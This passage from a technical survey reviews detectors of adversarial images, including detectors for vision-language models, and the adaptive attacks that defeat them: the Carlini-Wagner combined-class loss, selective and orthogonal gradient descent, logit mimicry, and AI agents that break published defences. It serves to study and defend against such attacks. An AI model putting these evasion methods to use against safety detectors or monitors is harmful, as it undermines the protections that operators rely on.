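The detection accuracy of LID and Mahalanobis distance depends heavily on the size of the attacker's change. *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested both on ImageNet with successful attacks that did not target the detector. SparseFool and EAD look for changes with a small ℓ1 size, while DDN and C&W look for changes with a small ℓ2 size. The table gives detection accuracy.

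| Attack | LID | Mahalanobis | Chen and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten steps, ℓ∞ budget 0.03 | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| C&W | 64.3% | 68.9% | 96.1% |
| DDN | 61.4% | 68.5% | 91.5% |
| EAD | 60.9% | 68.7% | 89.2% |
| SparseFool | 59.7% | 66.4% | 98.3% |

PGD uses its whole budget and drives the network to high confidence in the wrong label, so the features end up far from their original values. An attack that stops at the smallest successful change leaves the input just across the class boundary, where the network has low confidence. Chen and colleagues use this uncertainty to detect attacks. They compute the loss for the network's predicted label, take its gradient with respect to the pixels, and train one convolutional network on the size of this gradient and another on the image.

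The two networks complement each other. With the gradient alone, accuracy was 91.1% against DDN but 68.5% against C&W. With the image alone, it was 76.2% against DDN and 92.2% against C&W. An attacker could weaken the gradient signal by pushing the image further past the decision boundary, but would have to change the pixels more to do so.

### Choosing measures for vision-language models

Recent detectors apply similar ideas to models that handle both images and text. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the older distance measures on models such as CLIP, which places images and captions in a shared feature space.

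They compute four scores from an image's features: the average distance to its ten nearest neighbours in a batch of clean images, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), density, and Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis score uses one overall average rather than one per class, because these models don't assign images to a fixed set of classes. A logistic regression combines the LID scores from several layers, while each of the other scores has a single threshold. The defender fits the regression and sets the thresholds on a sample that is half clean and half adversarial.

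Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also give a theorem that an adversarial image is, on average, farther from random clean images than its original is. The theorem's main premise is that attacked features lie more than three times as far from the clean surface as clean features can. Being far from a surface does not by itself guarantee a greater average distance from the points on it. For example, the centre of a sphere is far from the surface but closer to the points on it than those points are, on average, to one another.

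The experiments are better evidence. On a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, all four scores had an AUROC of at least 96.6% on five datasets, against ten-step attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and neighbour distance was the best of the four. Results varied more on ALBEF, a model with extra layers that merge image and text features. When the attack targeted the merged features on ImageNet, the AUROC was 81.4% for Mahalanobis distance, 78.8% for LID and 51.9% for neighbour distance, which is close to guessing.

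*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) lets a learned dictionary supply the measurements. Its detector, SAEgis, adds sparse autoencoders to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images. Each autoencoder describes the model's activations with 32,768 features, of which only 64 are active at a time, and its training involves no adversarial images. The defender then

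1. runs clean and adversarial images through the model and scores each feature by its peak activation times the logarithm of one plus the number of image patches where it is active,
2. selects the 256 features whose average score rises most under attack,
3. counts how many of these are active per patch in a new image, and averages the count over three layers,
4. flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold that 2% of clean images exceed.

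The tests used three collections of images, one of them medical, and three attacks. Precision is the share of flagged images that are adversarial, and recall is the true positive rate. The table compares SAEgis with a simpler detector that checks whether the model's ordinary activations are more similar to the average for clean images or the average for adversarial ones. Both detectors combine the same three layers.

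| Test | SAEgis, precision | SAEgis, recall | Ordinary activations, precision | Ordinary activations, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same images and attack as in feature selection | 97.7% | 97.0% | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| Different collection of images | 93.1% | 96.2% | 71.4% | 99.9% |

Sparse features thus helped only when the kind of image changed. When only the attack changed, both detectors did about as well as before. Using a single layer was much less reliable. SAEgis detected between 28% and 58% of examples from a new attack when it used only the layer that passes visual features to the language model. With an early vision layer instead, it detected at least 83%, probably because different attacks leave similar fine textures.

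The 2% target did not hold on new kinds of images. Each test had 100 clean and 100 adversarial images, so the precision figures imply that SAEgis flagged about 8% of clean images on average. The implied rate was highest, at 22%, when the defender set up SAEgis on medical images and tested it on ordinary photographs. The threshold also came from only 100 clean images, so two or three unusual ones could shift it.

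The study also tested the autoencoder's reconstruction error, the signal MagNet relies on, and found a negligible difference between clean and adversarial images. This doesn't contradict Meng and Chen's results, because MagNet reconstructs pixels while SAEgis reconstructs activations, but it shows that an autoencoder trained on clean data can reconstruct adversarial inputs about as well as clean ones.

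### Testing a batch instead of a single input

A difference too small to show in one image may show in many. Grosse and colleagues, who proposed the extra class for adversarial examples, also suggested comparing a whole set of inputs with a set of clean ones. They used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

MMD² = E[ k(x, x′) + k(y, y′) − 2k(x, y) ],

where x and x′ are clean inputs, y and y′ come from the set under test, and k measures how similar two inputs are. MMD² is zero if inputs are as similar across the two sets as within them. In Carlini and Wagner's retest, it failed to detect C&W examples in sets of 100 MNIST digits, and even in a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

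Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, argue that MMD mainly compares averages, whereas attacks also change how widely the features spread. Their test uses the features from the layer before the classifier's output and computes two statistics. One is the squared difference between the spread of the batch and that of a clean reference set, where spread is

V = E[k(x, x)] − E[k(x, x′)].

To compute its other statistic, USAD adds weak random noise to each image 200 times, records how the features vary together, and compares these patterns between the two sets. Adversarial images often lie near a class boundary, where small changes should have a different effect. USAD combines the statistics as a Mahalanobis distance does, using their covariance on clean data.

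To set the threshold, USAD pools the batch with the reference set, divides the pool at random 100 times, and recomputes the combined statistic for each division. It raises an alarm if the original value exceeds about 95% of the recomputed values. If the batch is clean and comes from the same distribution as the reference set, the original division is equivalent to another random one, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5% for any batch size.

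Against five-step PGD on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, USAD detected every batch of ten adversarial images, while the best MMD test detected 75%. Real traffic would also contain legitimate inputs, which make an attack harder to detect. With a budget of 8/255, USAD detected 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000 when 10% of the images were adversarial. When 2% were adversarial, it detected at most 11% of batches at any size. Zhou and colleagues estimate that halving the adversarial share requires about four times as much data, and the reference set has to grow too. An attacker can therefore avoid detection by sending few adversarial inputs among many ordinary ones.

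The guarantee also depends on the clean data staying the same. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images collected to resemble CIFAR-10, the two statistics, used separately, raised false alarms for 7.8% and 9.8% of clean batches. An alarm does not identify which inputs in the batch are adversarial. Zhou and colleagues intend USAD as a monitor that triggers closer checks, not as a replacement for detectors that judge single inputs.

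### Attackers who know the detector

SAEgis has no published test against an attacker who knows about it. The three attacks used to test it were designed to fool vision-language models in general, so its results apply only to a zero-knowledge attacker.

Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the detector by adding the detector's loss to the C&W attack. The attack's success rate on ImageNet fell from 77.8% against the classifier alone to 7.0% against the classifier and detector together. But C&W normally succeeds on nearly every image when there is no defence, so 77.8% suggests that they used a weak version of the attack. They also don't report tuning the balance between the two losses, which can decide whether such an attack works.

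The table shows how GeoDetect and USAD performed when the attacker subtracted the detector's score from the attack's objective. The GeoDetect figures are for two versions of CLIP and two datasets of captioned photographs.

| Detector and measure of success | Attacker unaware | Attacker aware |
|---|---|---|
| GeoDetect, neighbour distance (AUROC) | 99.5–100% | 59.7–74.5% |
| GeoDetect, LID (AUROC) | 96.6–100% | 31.6–94.7% |
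| USAD, batches of 10 (share detected) | 100% | 81.8% |
| USAD, batches of 50 (share detected) | 100% | 100% |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe GeoDetect as robust in this test, but this is hard to reconcile with the results for neighbour distance. LID held up better in most cases, but the attack on it was not very strong. The attack gave the detector's score a fixed weight of 0.1, and on CLIP it computed LID from 20 neighbours while the detector used 100. In all four tests on the two models that merge image and text features, LID detected attacks on the merged features better when the attacker was aware of it. An informed attacker can always ignore the detector, so knowing about it should never make an attack easier to detect. A smaller reference batch may explain part of the rise in detection, but the rise also suggests that the attack was poorly optimised. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues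 also tried a selective-gradient attack, which alternates between fooling the model and evading the detector, and again call GeoDetect robust.

The USAD figures in the table come from PGD with five steps. Zhou and colleagues also ran a C&W attack for 200 steps against both the classifier and the detector. USAD then detected 44.8% of batches of 50, even though every image was adversarial, while a recent detector for single images detected none. The changes had an average ℓ2 length of 0.072, about a third of the length from changing every colour value by one level, so their small size probably explains part of the drop in detection. The attack used fixed loss weights, and tuning them might have lowered the detection rate further.

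## Fooling the classifier and the detector together

An attacker who knows about a detector has to meet three conditions with one altered image x′:

- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, so the change stays within the budget,
- f(x′) = t, so the classifier gives the label t that the attacker wants,
- g(x′) < φ, so the detector's score stays below the threshold φ, above which the system rejects the image.

PGD enforces the first condition at every step. Against a classifier alone, only the second condition remains, and the attacker uses it as the loss. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, point out that this no longer works once a detector is added. The second and third conditions both depend on complicated functions of the pixels, and gradient descent can optimise only one quantity at a time. The attacker must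 therefore combine the two, and the attack's success depends heavily on how well this is done.

### Treating "adversarial" as one more class

The network of Grosse and colleagues already has an extra class for adversarial examples, so an ordinary targeted attack is enough. The attacker asks for the label "dog" and treats "adversarial" as one more wrong answer. In their 2017 survey, Carlini and Wagner built the same situation for detectors that are separate from the classifier. If the classifier has N classes with raw scores Z_F(x)ᵢ, and the detector outputs a raw score Z_D(x) that is positive when it flags the image, they define

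G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i = 1, …, N,

G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ.

When Z_D is positive, the factor in brackets exceeds 1, so class N+1 gets the highest score. When Z_D is negative, the classifier's own top class does. Both cases require the top raw score to be positive, which the attacker can ensure by adding the same large constant to all of the classifier's scores.

Suppose that the classifier has three classes and that the attacker wants to turn a cat into a dog.

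| Image | Cat | Dog | Truck | Z_D | "Adversarial" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 5 | 2 | −0.5 | 4 | accepted as a cat |
| After an ordinary attack | 6 | 9 | 2 | 0.5 | 13.5 | rejected |
| After an attack on G | 7 | 9 | 2 | −0.1 | 8.1 | accepted as a dog |

The C&W loss compares the target's score with the highest other score. In the second row, "adversarial" has the highest other score, so following the gradient helps fool the detector. If "cat" had that score again, following the gradient would help fool the classifier. An image that G labels "dog" fools both the classifier and the detector.

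### Why the scale of the loss matters

Carlini and Wagner designed G to be mostly linear because no single constant c in the C&W attack suits slopes that differ greatly. Adding the detector's probability of an attack to the loss would introduce such slopes, as the classifier's probabilities do, because the probability is nearly flat when the detector is confident. Its slope with respect to Z_D is about 2,500 times as large at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.9999.

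Carlini and Wagner first attacked the dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues by putting its uncertainty score into G in place of Z_D, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They traced the attack's failure to the detector computing its uncertainty score from probabilities instead of raw scores. A designer who had stopped after this attack could have reported that the detector partly withstood an attacker with perfect knowledge.

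For their second attempt, they dropped the uncertainty score altogether. They drew K random patterns of switched-off units, which gives K fixed networks with raw scores Z₁, …, Z_K, and minimised the sum of the C&W losses over all of them:

ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ ℓ_{Zⱼ}(x′).

If all K networks give the label "dog", other random patterns will probably give it too, and the uncertainty will be low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

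The density detector needed another approach. Carlini and Wagner added the penalty

max( −log KDE(x′) − m, 0 ),

where KDE is the detector's density score and m is the median of −log KDE on the training set. The logarithm probably helps for the same reason as raw scores do, since the density is an average of exponentials and can vary over many orders of magnitude. The attack ran in two phases. It first found an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector usually flagged, and then altered it until the penalty was gone. This allowed a different c for each phase.

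### How much larger the changes became

The C&W attack searches for the smallest change that works, so the main result is how much a detector increases the average ℓ2 size of that change. The last column shows the new size divided by √N, which is a typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value.

| Detector and data | No detector | With detector | Typical change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse), MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 8% of the range |
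| Separate network (Gong), MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 8% of the range |
| Density (Feinman), MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 14% of the range |
| Dropout (Feinman), MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 13% of the range |
| Hidden layer (Metzen), CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 1 level of 255 |
| Dropout (Feinman), CIFAR-10 | about a fifth of 1.1 | 1.1 | 5 levels of 255 |

The attacks on the two simpler trained detectors, Grosse's and Gong's, succeeded every time, with changes about 10% larger than before. On CIFAR-10, the increase for these two was under 5%. The detector of Metzen and colleagues made the changes 34% larger, but they had been so small to begin with that the altered photographs still looked identical to the originals.

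Carlini and Wagner judged that people would begin to notice the changes only on MNIST, when the changes were large enough to evade the density and dropout detectors. The figure for the density detector may overstate its protection, because the attack continued until the altered digit had a higher density than half of the training digits. A detector that rejects 5% of clean digits would accept much less typical ones, so an attacker who aimed only for that threshold could probably have used a smaller change.

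Dropout was the only one of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. On CIFAR-10, it made the change needed to fool both the classifier and the detector about five times as large, though still invisible. Carlini and Wagner regarded randomness as the most promising direction for later work. They were not surprised that trained detector networks did worst, since these are also neural networks, which attackers can fool.

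### Attacking without the detector's parameters

Keeping the detector's parameters secret helped little. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half and trained one detector of Metzen's design on each half. The attacker had full access to the classifier and one detector, made images that fooled both, and tried them on the other detector. Even images that only just fooled the first detector fooled the second 84% of the time.

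The attacker can raise this rate by choosing a larger margin κ in the C&W loss. With G, the target's score must also exceed the "adversarial" class's score by that margin, so a larger κ moves the image further past both the classifier's boundary and the detector's. The attack can then still succeed when the two detectors differ somewhat. Raising κ increased the success rate to 98% but made the changes to the image 28% larger on average. These transfer results are for MNIST, although the paper's other tests of this detector used CIFAR-10.

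For the extra-class design, the attacker had no access to the defended network and instead attacked a copy trained on the other half of the data. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with an average ℓ2 distortion of 5.3. That is more than twice the 2.26 needed with full access, and above the level at which people began to notice the changes. But the same kind of transfer attack on an undefended network needed 5.1, so nearly all of the extra distortion came from the attacker's lack of access rather than from the detector.

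Secrecy protected the density detector even less. An attacker with only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender also had, could estimate the density well enough to evade the detector with changes of the same size as before.

Against dropout, 90% of the adversarial examples transferred to a network trained on different data. Making the changes 15% larger raised this to 98%. The attack with full access was already designed to work without knowing the random dropout pattern, which is much like not knowing the network.

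### How a weighted sum wastes the budget

G works with attacks that look for the smallest successful change. Many later tests used a fixed budget and PGD, usually with the simpler objective

L(x′) + λ · g(x′),

where L is the classifier's loss for the target label, g is the detector's score, and λ sets how much weight the detector gets. The attacker tries to make the sum as small as possible.

But the sum can be small without both conditions being met. Suppose the detector accepts any image with a score below zero. Lowering the score from 1 to −0.1 gets the image past the detector, and lowering it further to −5 gains the attacker nothing. Both changes reduce the sum, so the attack may use its remaining budget to keep lowering the score while the classifier still labels the image correctly. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste. The attack can also waste perturbation on the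 classifier, making it confidently wrong while the detector still rejects the image.

A better λ may fix this, but the attacker doesn't know the right value in advance, and it may differ between images. A value that suits the first steps of an attack, when the image is far from the target class, may also be wrong near the end, and in the worst case no fixed λ works throughout.

### Selective and orthogonal descent

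One of the two alternatives Bryniarski and colleagues propose is selective gradient descent, in which the attacker checks the classifier's label before each step. If the image doesn't yet have the target label, the step lowers the classifier's loss; otherwise it lowers the detector's score. Because the two gradients are never added, their relative size no longer matters.

Selective descent can still oscillate if lowering one quantity raises the other, because each step then undoes part of the previous one. Orthogonal gradient descent chooses between the two gradients in the same way, but removes the chosen gradient's component along the other before taking the step. To first order, the step then leaves the other quantity unchanged.

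Take an image with only two pixels. The classifier's loss has the gradient (3, 1), and the detector's score has the gradient (−1, 1). Their dot product is 3 · (−1) + 1 · 1 = −2. It is negative, so a step that lowers one quantity raises the other. The squared length of the detector's gradient is 2, so the component of (3, 1) along it is

(−2/2) · (−1, 1) = (1, −1).

Subtracting this leaves (3, 1) − (1, −1) = (2, 2), which is perpendicular to (−1, 1). The table shows how both quantities change when the attacker subtracts 0.1 times each direction from the image.

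| Direction | Classifier's loss | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's gradient alone, (3, 1) | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Weighted sum with λ = 5, (−2, 6) | 0 | −0.8 |
| Orthogonal part, (2, 2) | −0.8 | 0 |

The weighted-sum step does not reduce the classifier's loss, so it achieves nothing if the detector already accepts the image. The orthogonal step keeps 80% of the reduction in the classifier's loss without triggering the detector.

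Once the image has the target label, the attack switches to lowering the detector's score while keeping the classifier's loss the same. Removing the component along (3, 1) from the detector's gradient leaves (−0.4, 1.2), and the same step size lowers the detector's score by 0.16.

In this example, a weighted sum with λ = 1 would also have given (2, 2). In general, the orthogonal direction for a classifier step is a weighted sum with

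λ = −(∇L · ∇g) / ‖∇g‖²,

recalculated at every step. The attacker no longer has to guess λ, but the method has drawbacks. If the two gradients happen to agree, λ becomes negative, and the method removes a component that would have helped with both goals. The step is also only neutral to first order, so a large one may still change the other quantity. And Bryniarski and colleagues write the update with the gradient itself, whereas standard ℓ∞ PGD takes the sign of each entry. Taking signs afterwards would generally bring back part of the removed component.

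### Four more detectors broken

Bryniarski and colleagues tested orthogonal descent on four recently published detectors. They tested selective descent on three of these, skipping the steganalysis detector (the last one below) because it is slow to run.

In a **honeypot** defence, the defender trains the classifier to respond to planted patterns, which gradient attacks then tend to reproduce. The defender flags images whose activations resemble the stored response to those patterns.

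**Dense-layer analysis.** A second network reads the activations of the classifier's fully connected layers and decides whether the image is adversarial.

The **sensitivity inconsistency detector** compares the original classifier's output with that of a second classifier, which has a built-in wavelet transform and labels the same image. The theory is that adversarial examples lie near sharply curved decision boundaries and are sensitive to small shifts in them.

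A steganalysis method, originally developed to find messages hidden in pictures, measures how the differences between neighbouring pixels depend on one another. A classifier then looks for unusual patterns in these measurements.

The table gives the success rate of attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, about 2.5 levels out of 255. An attack succeeds if the classifier gives the image a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector accepts the image. Where both methods were tried, the new result is from the more successful one.

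| Detector | Data | Original result | New result, 5% false positives | New result, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 93% |
| Dense-layer analysis | CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 83% | 44% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 93% | 77% |
| Steganalysis | ImageNet | 3% | 98.8% | 54% |

The original figures come from the designers' own tests, which used other attacks, so the comparison is rough. But the new figures are damaging on their own. With the usual budget of 8/255, all four attacks succeeded every time when the detector was set to a 5% false positive rate. Even a defender willing to reject half of all legitimate images would have stopped fewer than 40% of those attacks. The CIFAR-10 attacks took a few minutes each on a single graphics processor.

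Orthogonal descent was not always the better method. Against dense-layer analysis, it succeeded 37% of the time at the smaller budget, compared with 83% for selective descent. Perhaps the two gradients often pointed in similar directions there, so removing their shared component slowed the attack. Against the sensitivity inconsistency detector, the two methods were nearly equal at 5% false positives (93% and 91%), but orthogonal descent succeeded far more often at 50% (77% and 49%). An attacker should therefore try both. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly to every new defence.

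Carlini (2020) had already broken the basic version of the honeypot defence in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*. He reduced its true positive rate to 0% and its AUROC to 0.02, which means that adversarial images almost always looked less suspicious than clean ones. He published a recording of the whole process, which took two and a half hours. The designers responded by adding randomness and reading more layers. Bryniarski and colleagues defeated a version that ignores a random selection of neurons when it compares activations. The designers of the honeypot and dense-layer defences confirmed that the images from this attack evaded their detectors.

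The steganalysis result needs more caution because Bryniarski and colleagues did not test the published system directly. The original software was written in another programming language and used an ensemble of classifiers that is hard to differentiate, so they rewrote the feature extraction and trained a small neural network on the features instead. They also left out a more elaborate set of features from the same paper, expecting it to add little. Their attack therefore shows only that the features they used don't reliably reveal adversarial images. Against the other three detectors, the attack could make altered images look less suspicious than clean ones. Here it made the two about equally suspicious, which was enough to defeat the detector.

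### What an attack needs from the detector

All of these attacks use a quantity that falls gradually as the image gets closer to evading the detector, and the gradient of that quantity. A detector that is a neural network provides both. For other detectors, the attackers used substitutes. A random sample of 100 training images was enough to approximate the density score, and K fixed networks replaced random dropout. For steganalysis, which rounds pixel differences and counts them, Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the counting with a differentiable approximation, much as BPDA does for front ends. An attacker without the detector's parameters can train a copy of it.

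The substitute can be inexact as long as it guides the attacker's search. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, describe a detector that flags an image if its label changes after rounding and, for more complex images, smoothing. The detector caught 95% of adversarial examples made by attackers unaware of it. To test an informed attacker, they ran a C&W attack that also required the image and its cleaned version to get the same label. It succeeded 67% of the time, and they called the detector a promising defence because informed attacks on several earlier detectors had nearly always succeeded.

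But 67% is a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. An attacker searching for images that survive rounding needs a smooth stand-in for the rounding step, such as BPDA, which Athalye and colleagues did not introduce until the following year. Li and Li, who designed the cascade of linear classifiers, also proposed blurring each image with a 3 × 3 average before classifying it, but blurring alone does not hinder an attacker. Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as an additional convolutional layer and attacked the whole network, and the average size of the change to the image did not increase.

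### The same attacks on recent detectors

Researchers have tested several detectors from 2025 and 2026 against versions of these attacks. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) also directly measured the conflict between the attacker's two goals. Their detector combines two scores. One measures how well small networks, trained on clean images, can reconstruct the classifier's earlier layers from its last hidden layer. The other measures how much the output changes when the image is slightly transformed. For 1,000 successful PGD examples, they compared the gradient for fooling the classifier with the gradient for lowering the reconstruction score.

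The two gradients pointed in partly opposite directions for 99.8% of the images, with a median cosine of −0.76, where −1 would be exactly opposite. At that median, an orthogonal step keeps only about 42% of the progress that the full gradient would make, compared with 80% in the two-pixel example, where the cosine is −0.45. A conflict this strong makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

Yun and colleagues report robust accuracy with detection, the share of initially correct images that the attacker could not get both mislabelled and accepted. Under orthogonal descent on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, the new detector scored 33.7%, while BEYOND, an earlier detector that relies on a large separate network, scored 13.8%. At the smaller budget of 0.01, BEYOND did better, with 88.4% against 75.4%.

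A plain weighted sum did more damage to the new detector than orthogonal descent. Yun and colleagues tried three weights at the larger budget.

| Weight λ on the detector's score | 5% false positives | 25% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 23.4% | 54.3% |
| 0.5 | 22.6% | 51.2% |
| 1 | 20.7% | 44.5% |

The largest weight lowered accuracy the most at both thresholds, although at 5% the differences are within the variation between runs. A weight above 1 might have lowered it further. The result shows that a weighted sum can still be a strong attack if the attacker happens to choose a suitable weight.

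When Yun and colleagues combined their detector with an adversarially trained classifier, robust accuracy under the same attack stayed above 93%. This result is doubtful because the attack was so effective against the detector with an ordinary classifier. Adversarial training tends to shrink a classifier's gradients, which could unbalance the attack's two terms and make it work mostly on the detector. Testing a wider range of weights, or selective descent, would show whether that happened. To check for gradient masking, Yun and colleagues also ran an attack that uses no gradients, and robust accuracy was 97.6% even with the ordinary classifier. But that attack only queried the classifier's output and did not try to evade the detector, so the result is weak evidence on whether the detector's gradients are misleading.

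Detectors that use simpler scores offer almost no resistance. *Learning to Verify* attacked four detectors on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 with a budget of 8/255, targeting each detector's own score. The four scores were the classifier's confidence in its top label, its "energy" (which combines the raw scores of all classes), a simplified Mahalanobis distance, and the output of a logistic regression on hidden activations. Between 97% and 100% of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the detector.

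On CIFAR-10, all four had an AUROC of about 3% or less, so the altered images looked more legitimate than nearly all clean ones. This was far more than the attacker needed. In Bryniarski and colleagues' terms, the attack wasted much of its budget, but at 8/255 it had enough to spare. For the confidence score, fooling the classifier and fooling the detector probably conflicted little to begin with, because pushing the classifier towards high confidence in the wrong label also makes the image look normal to the detector.

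Designing an attack for a particular defence takes time and expertise, and researchers have begun to automate it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course, covering all kinds of defence against adversarial images, including detectors. An AI agent receives a defence's paper and code and has to produce adversarial images that defeat it. In the conference version of the study, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones those agents used. Some of the defences already had published attacks, but in the first version of the study, giving the agents the attack paper did not significantly raise their success rate.

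## Retraining the detector against attackers who know it

Defenders can train the detector on attacks that target it, as adversarial training does for classifiers. Metzen and colleagues tried this in the 2017 paper that introduced their detector.

### Dynamic adversary training

Their attack works on both models at once. Let J_cls be the classifier's loss for the correct label and J_det the detector's loss for the label "adversarial". Each step adds

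α · [ (1 − σ) · sgn(∇J_cls) + σ · sgn(∇J_det) ]

to the image and, as in PGD, keeps the result within the budget. The number σ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight goes to evading the detector. Because the formula adds signs instead of gradients, a steep loss can't drown out a shallow one. Where the two signs agree, a colour value moves by α. Where they conflict, it moves by α · |1 − 2σ| in the direction with more weight. With σ = 0.3 and the paper's α of 0.25 levels (out of 255), that is 0.25 or 0.1 levels per step.

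In dynamic adversary training, the defender uses the current detector to generate new adversarial examples for every training batch. The attack alters each image with probability one half and draws the weighting σ at random from 0 to 1, so the detector learns to resist many different weightings. The classifier stays fixed. Metzen and colleagues found that training converged without careful tuning, although the detector could have kept forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones.

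They tested the hardened detector on CIFAR-10, where the attacker could change each colour value by at most one level, and counted only images that fooled the classifier. For σ = 0.3 and 0.4, a detector trained on ordinary attacks did little better than guessing, and the classifier's accuracy was below 30%. The hardened detector was more than 70% accurate for every σ they tried.

An accuracy of 70% is modest, since a detector that catches 60% of adversarial images and flags 20% of clean ones reaches it. The attack was also weak, because it extended a ten-step method, took small steps, and used an eighth of the usual budget. Metzen and colleagues test each value of σ separately, but an attacker could try every value on each image and keep whichever worked. They suggest that hardening may leave fewer images that fool both models, or may make such images harder to find by gradient descent. The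 second effect would be gradient masking, and results from this attack can't distinguish it from the first.

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, train the detector on stronger attacks, selective and orthogonal gradient descent, and also leave the classifier unchanged. They report that detectors became significantly better at catching informed attacks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet. Testing against other kinds of attack would be useful, since an attack using a plain weighted sum did more damage to the detector of Yun and colleagues than orthogonal descent did.

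### When retraining had nothing to work with

In *The Odds are Odd* (2019), Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proposed an odds-based test that adds random noise to an image and measures how the classifier's raw scores change. Suppose an attacked photograph of a dog scores 10 for "cat" and 7 for "dog", and noise changes these to 8 and 8.5 on average. The score for "dog" minus the score for "cat" rises from −3 to 0.5. For a real cat, it might rise only from −6 to −5.5. The test flags an image if the rise for any class is unusually large compared with clean images. It caught 99% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 with 1% false positives.

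Tramèr and colleagues saw that a large rise can have two causes. Added noise easily pushes an image close to the class boundary, such as a C&W example, back across it. PGD gives the wrong label an abnormally large lead, which noise then reduces. The designers had tested an attack that averaged over the noise, but this addressed only the first cause. Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over the noise, but they made the altered image's raw scores match those of a clean image from the target class. The test then detected none of their examples at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, where its designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%.

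Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently found a very similar attack. Their "logit mimicry" matches the average scores of the target class, with and without noise. At a 5% false positive rate, the test caught at most 2.2% of these examples.

They then tried to repair the detector by replacing its fixed test with a small neural network that takes 20 inputs: the image's ten raw scores and the ten averages over its noisy copies. After training on mimicry examples, the network detected 62.7% of new ones at a 5% false positive rate. An adaptive attack that added the network's loss to the mimicry objective cut the detection rate to 1.7%. Finally, they repeated the cycle 25 times, each time attacking the current detector and training it further on 1,000 of the resulting images and 1,000 clean ones.

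| Detector | Mimicry examples caught | Adaptive examples caught |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once on mimicry | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| After 25 rounds of retraining | 83.1% | 2.9% |

The retrained detector detected the old attack more often but still failed against a new one. It flagged adaptive examples less often than clean images.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that raw scores can't reveal adversarial examples. Twenty-five rounds with one small network don't prove this, but a more general argument supports it. If an attacker can give an altered image the same scores as a clean one, both with and without noise, no detector that uses only those scores can tell the two apart, however long it is trained. Matching the scores is hard when the classifier is adversarially trained. Tramèr and colleagues leave open how well the odds-based test would work with such a classifier.

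### One detector for each class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, train a separate detector for each class, which reads the image itself. The detector hₖ for class k learns to accept real images of that class and to reject images of all other classes, even after an attacker has altered them to get accepted:

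min E over x outside class k [ max over allowed e of L(hₖ(x + e), 0) ] + E over x in class k [ L(hₖ(x), 1) ].

Here 1 means "accept" and 0 means "reject". The method is asymmetrical because it attacks only images from outside the class during training. Strictly, hₖ needs to reject only the altered images that the classifier labels k. Yin and colleagues drop that condition, which makes the task harder but makes the detectors independent of any particular classifier.

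The defender can use the detectors in two ways. In the integrated version, an ordinary classifier chooses a label and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. In the generative version, the system chooses the label whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is low.

On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues trained their detectors against 40-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. The first two detectors had AUROCs of about 92% and 95%, and increasing the attack to 500 steps lowered these by at most about half a percentage point. When the system rejected 5% of clean images, evading it required changes with an average ℓ2 length of 1.5, compared with 1.1 for the dropout detector that did best in Carlini and Wagner's survey.

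Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defence to withstand their attacks because it was simple and its designers had tested it with an adaptive attack. But after fooling the classifier, that adaptive attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors, even though only the detector for the classifier's current label mattered. If the classifier's label was "truck", the attack might use its budget to raise the "deer" detector's score. Against the generative version, the attack could raise every detector's score equally and leave the label unchanged.

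The new attack used a target label chosen in advance. Against the integrated version, it first made the classifier output that label by a small margin, then raised the matching detector's score. It ran 100 steps for each of the nine wrong labels and kept the best result.

| Version | Robust accuracy, designers' attack | Robust accuracy, new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

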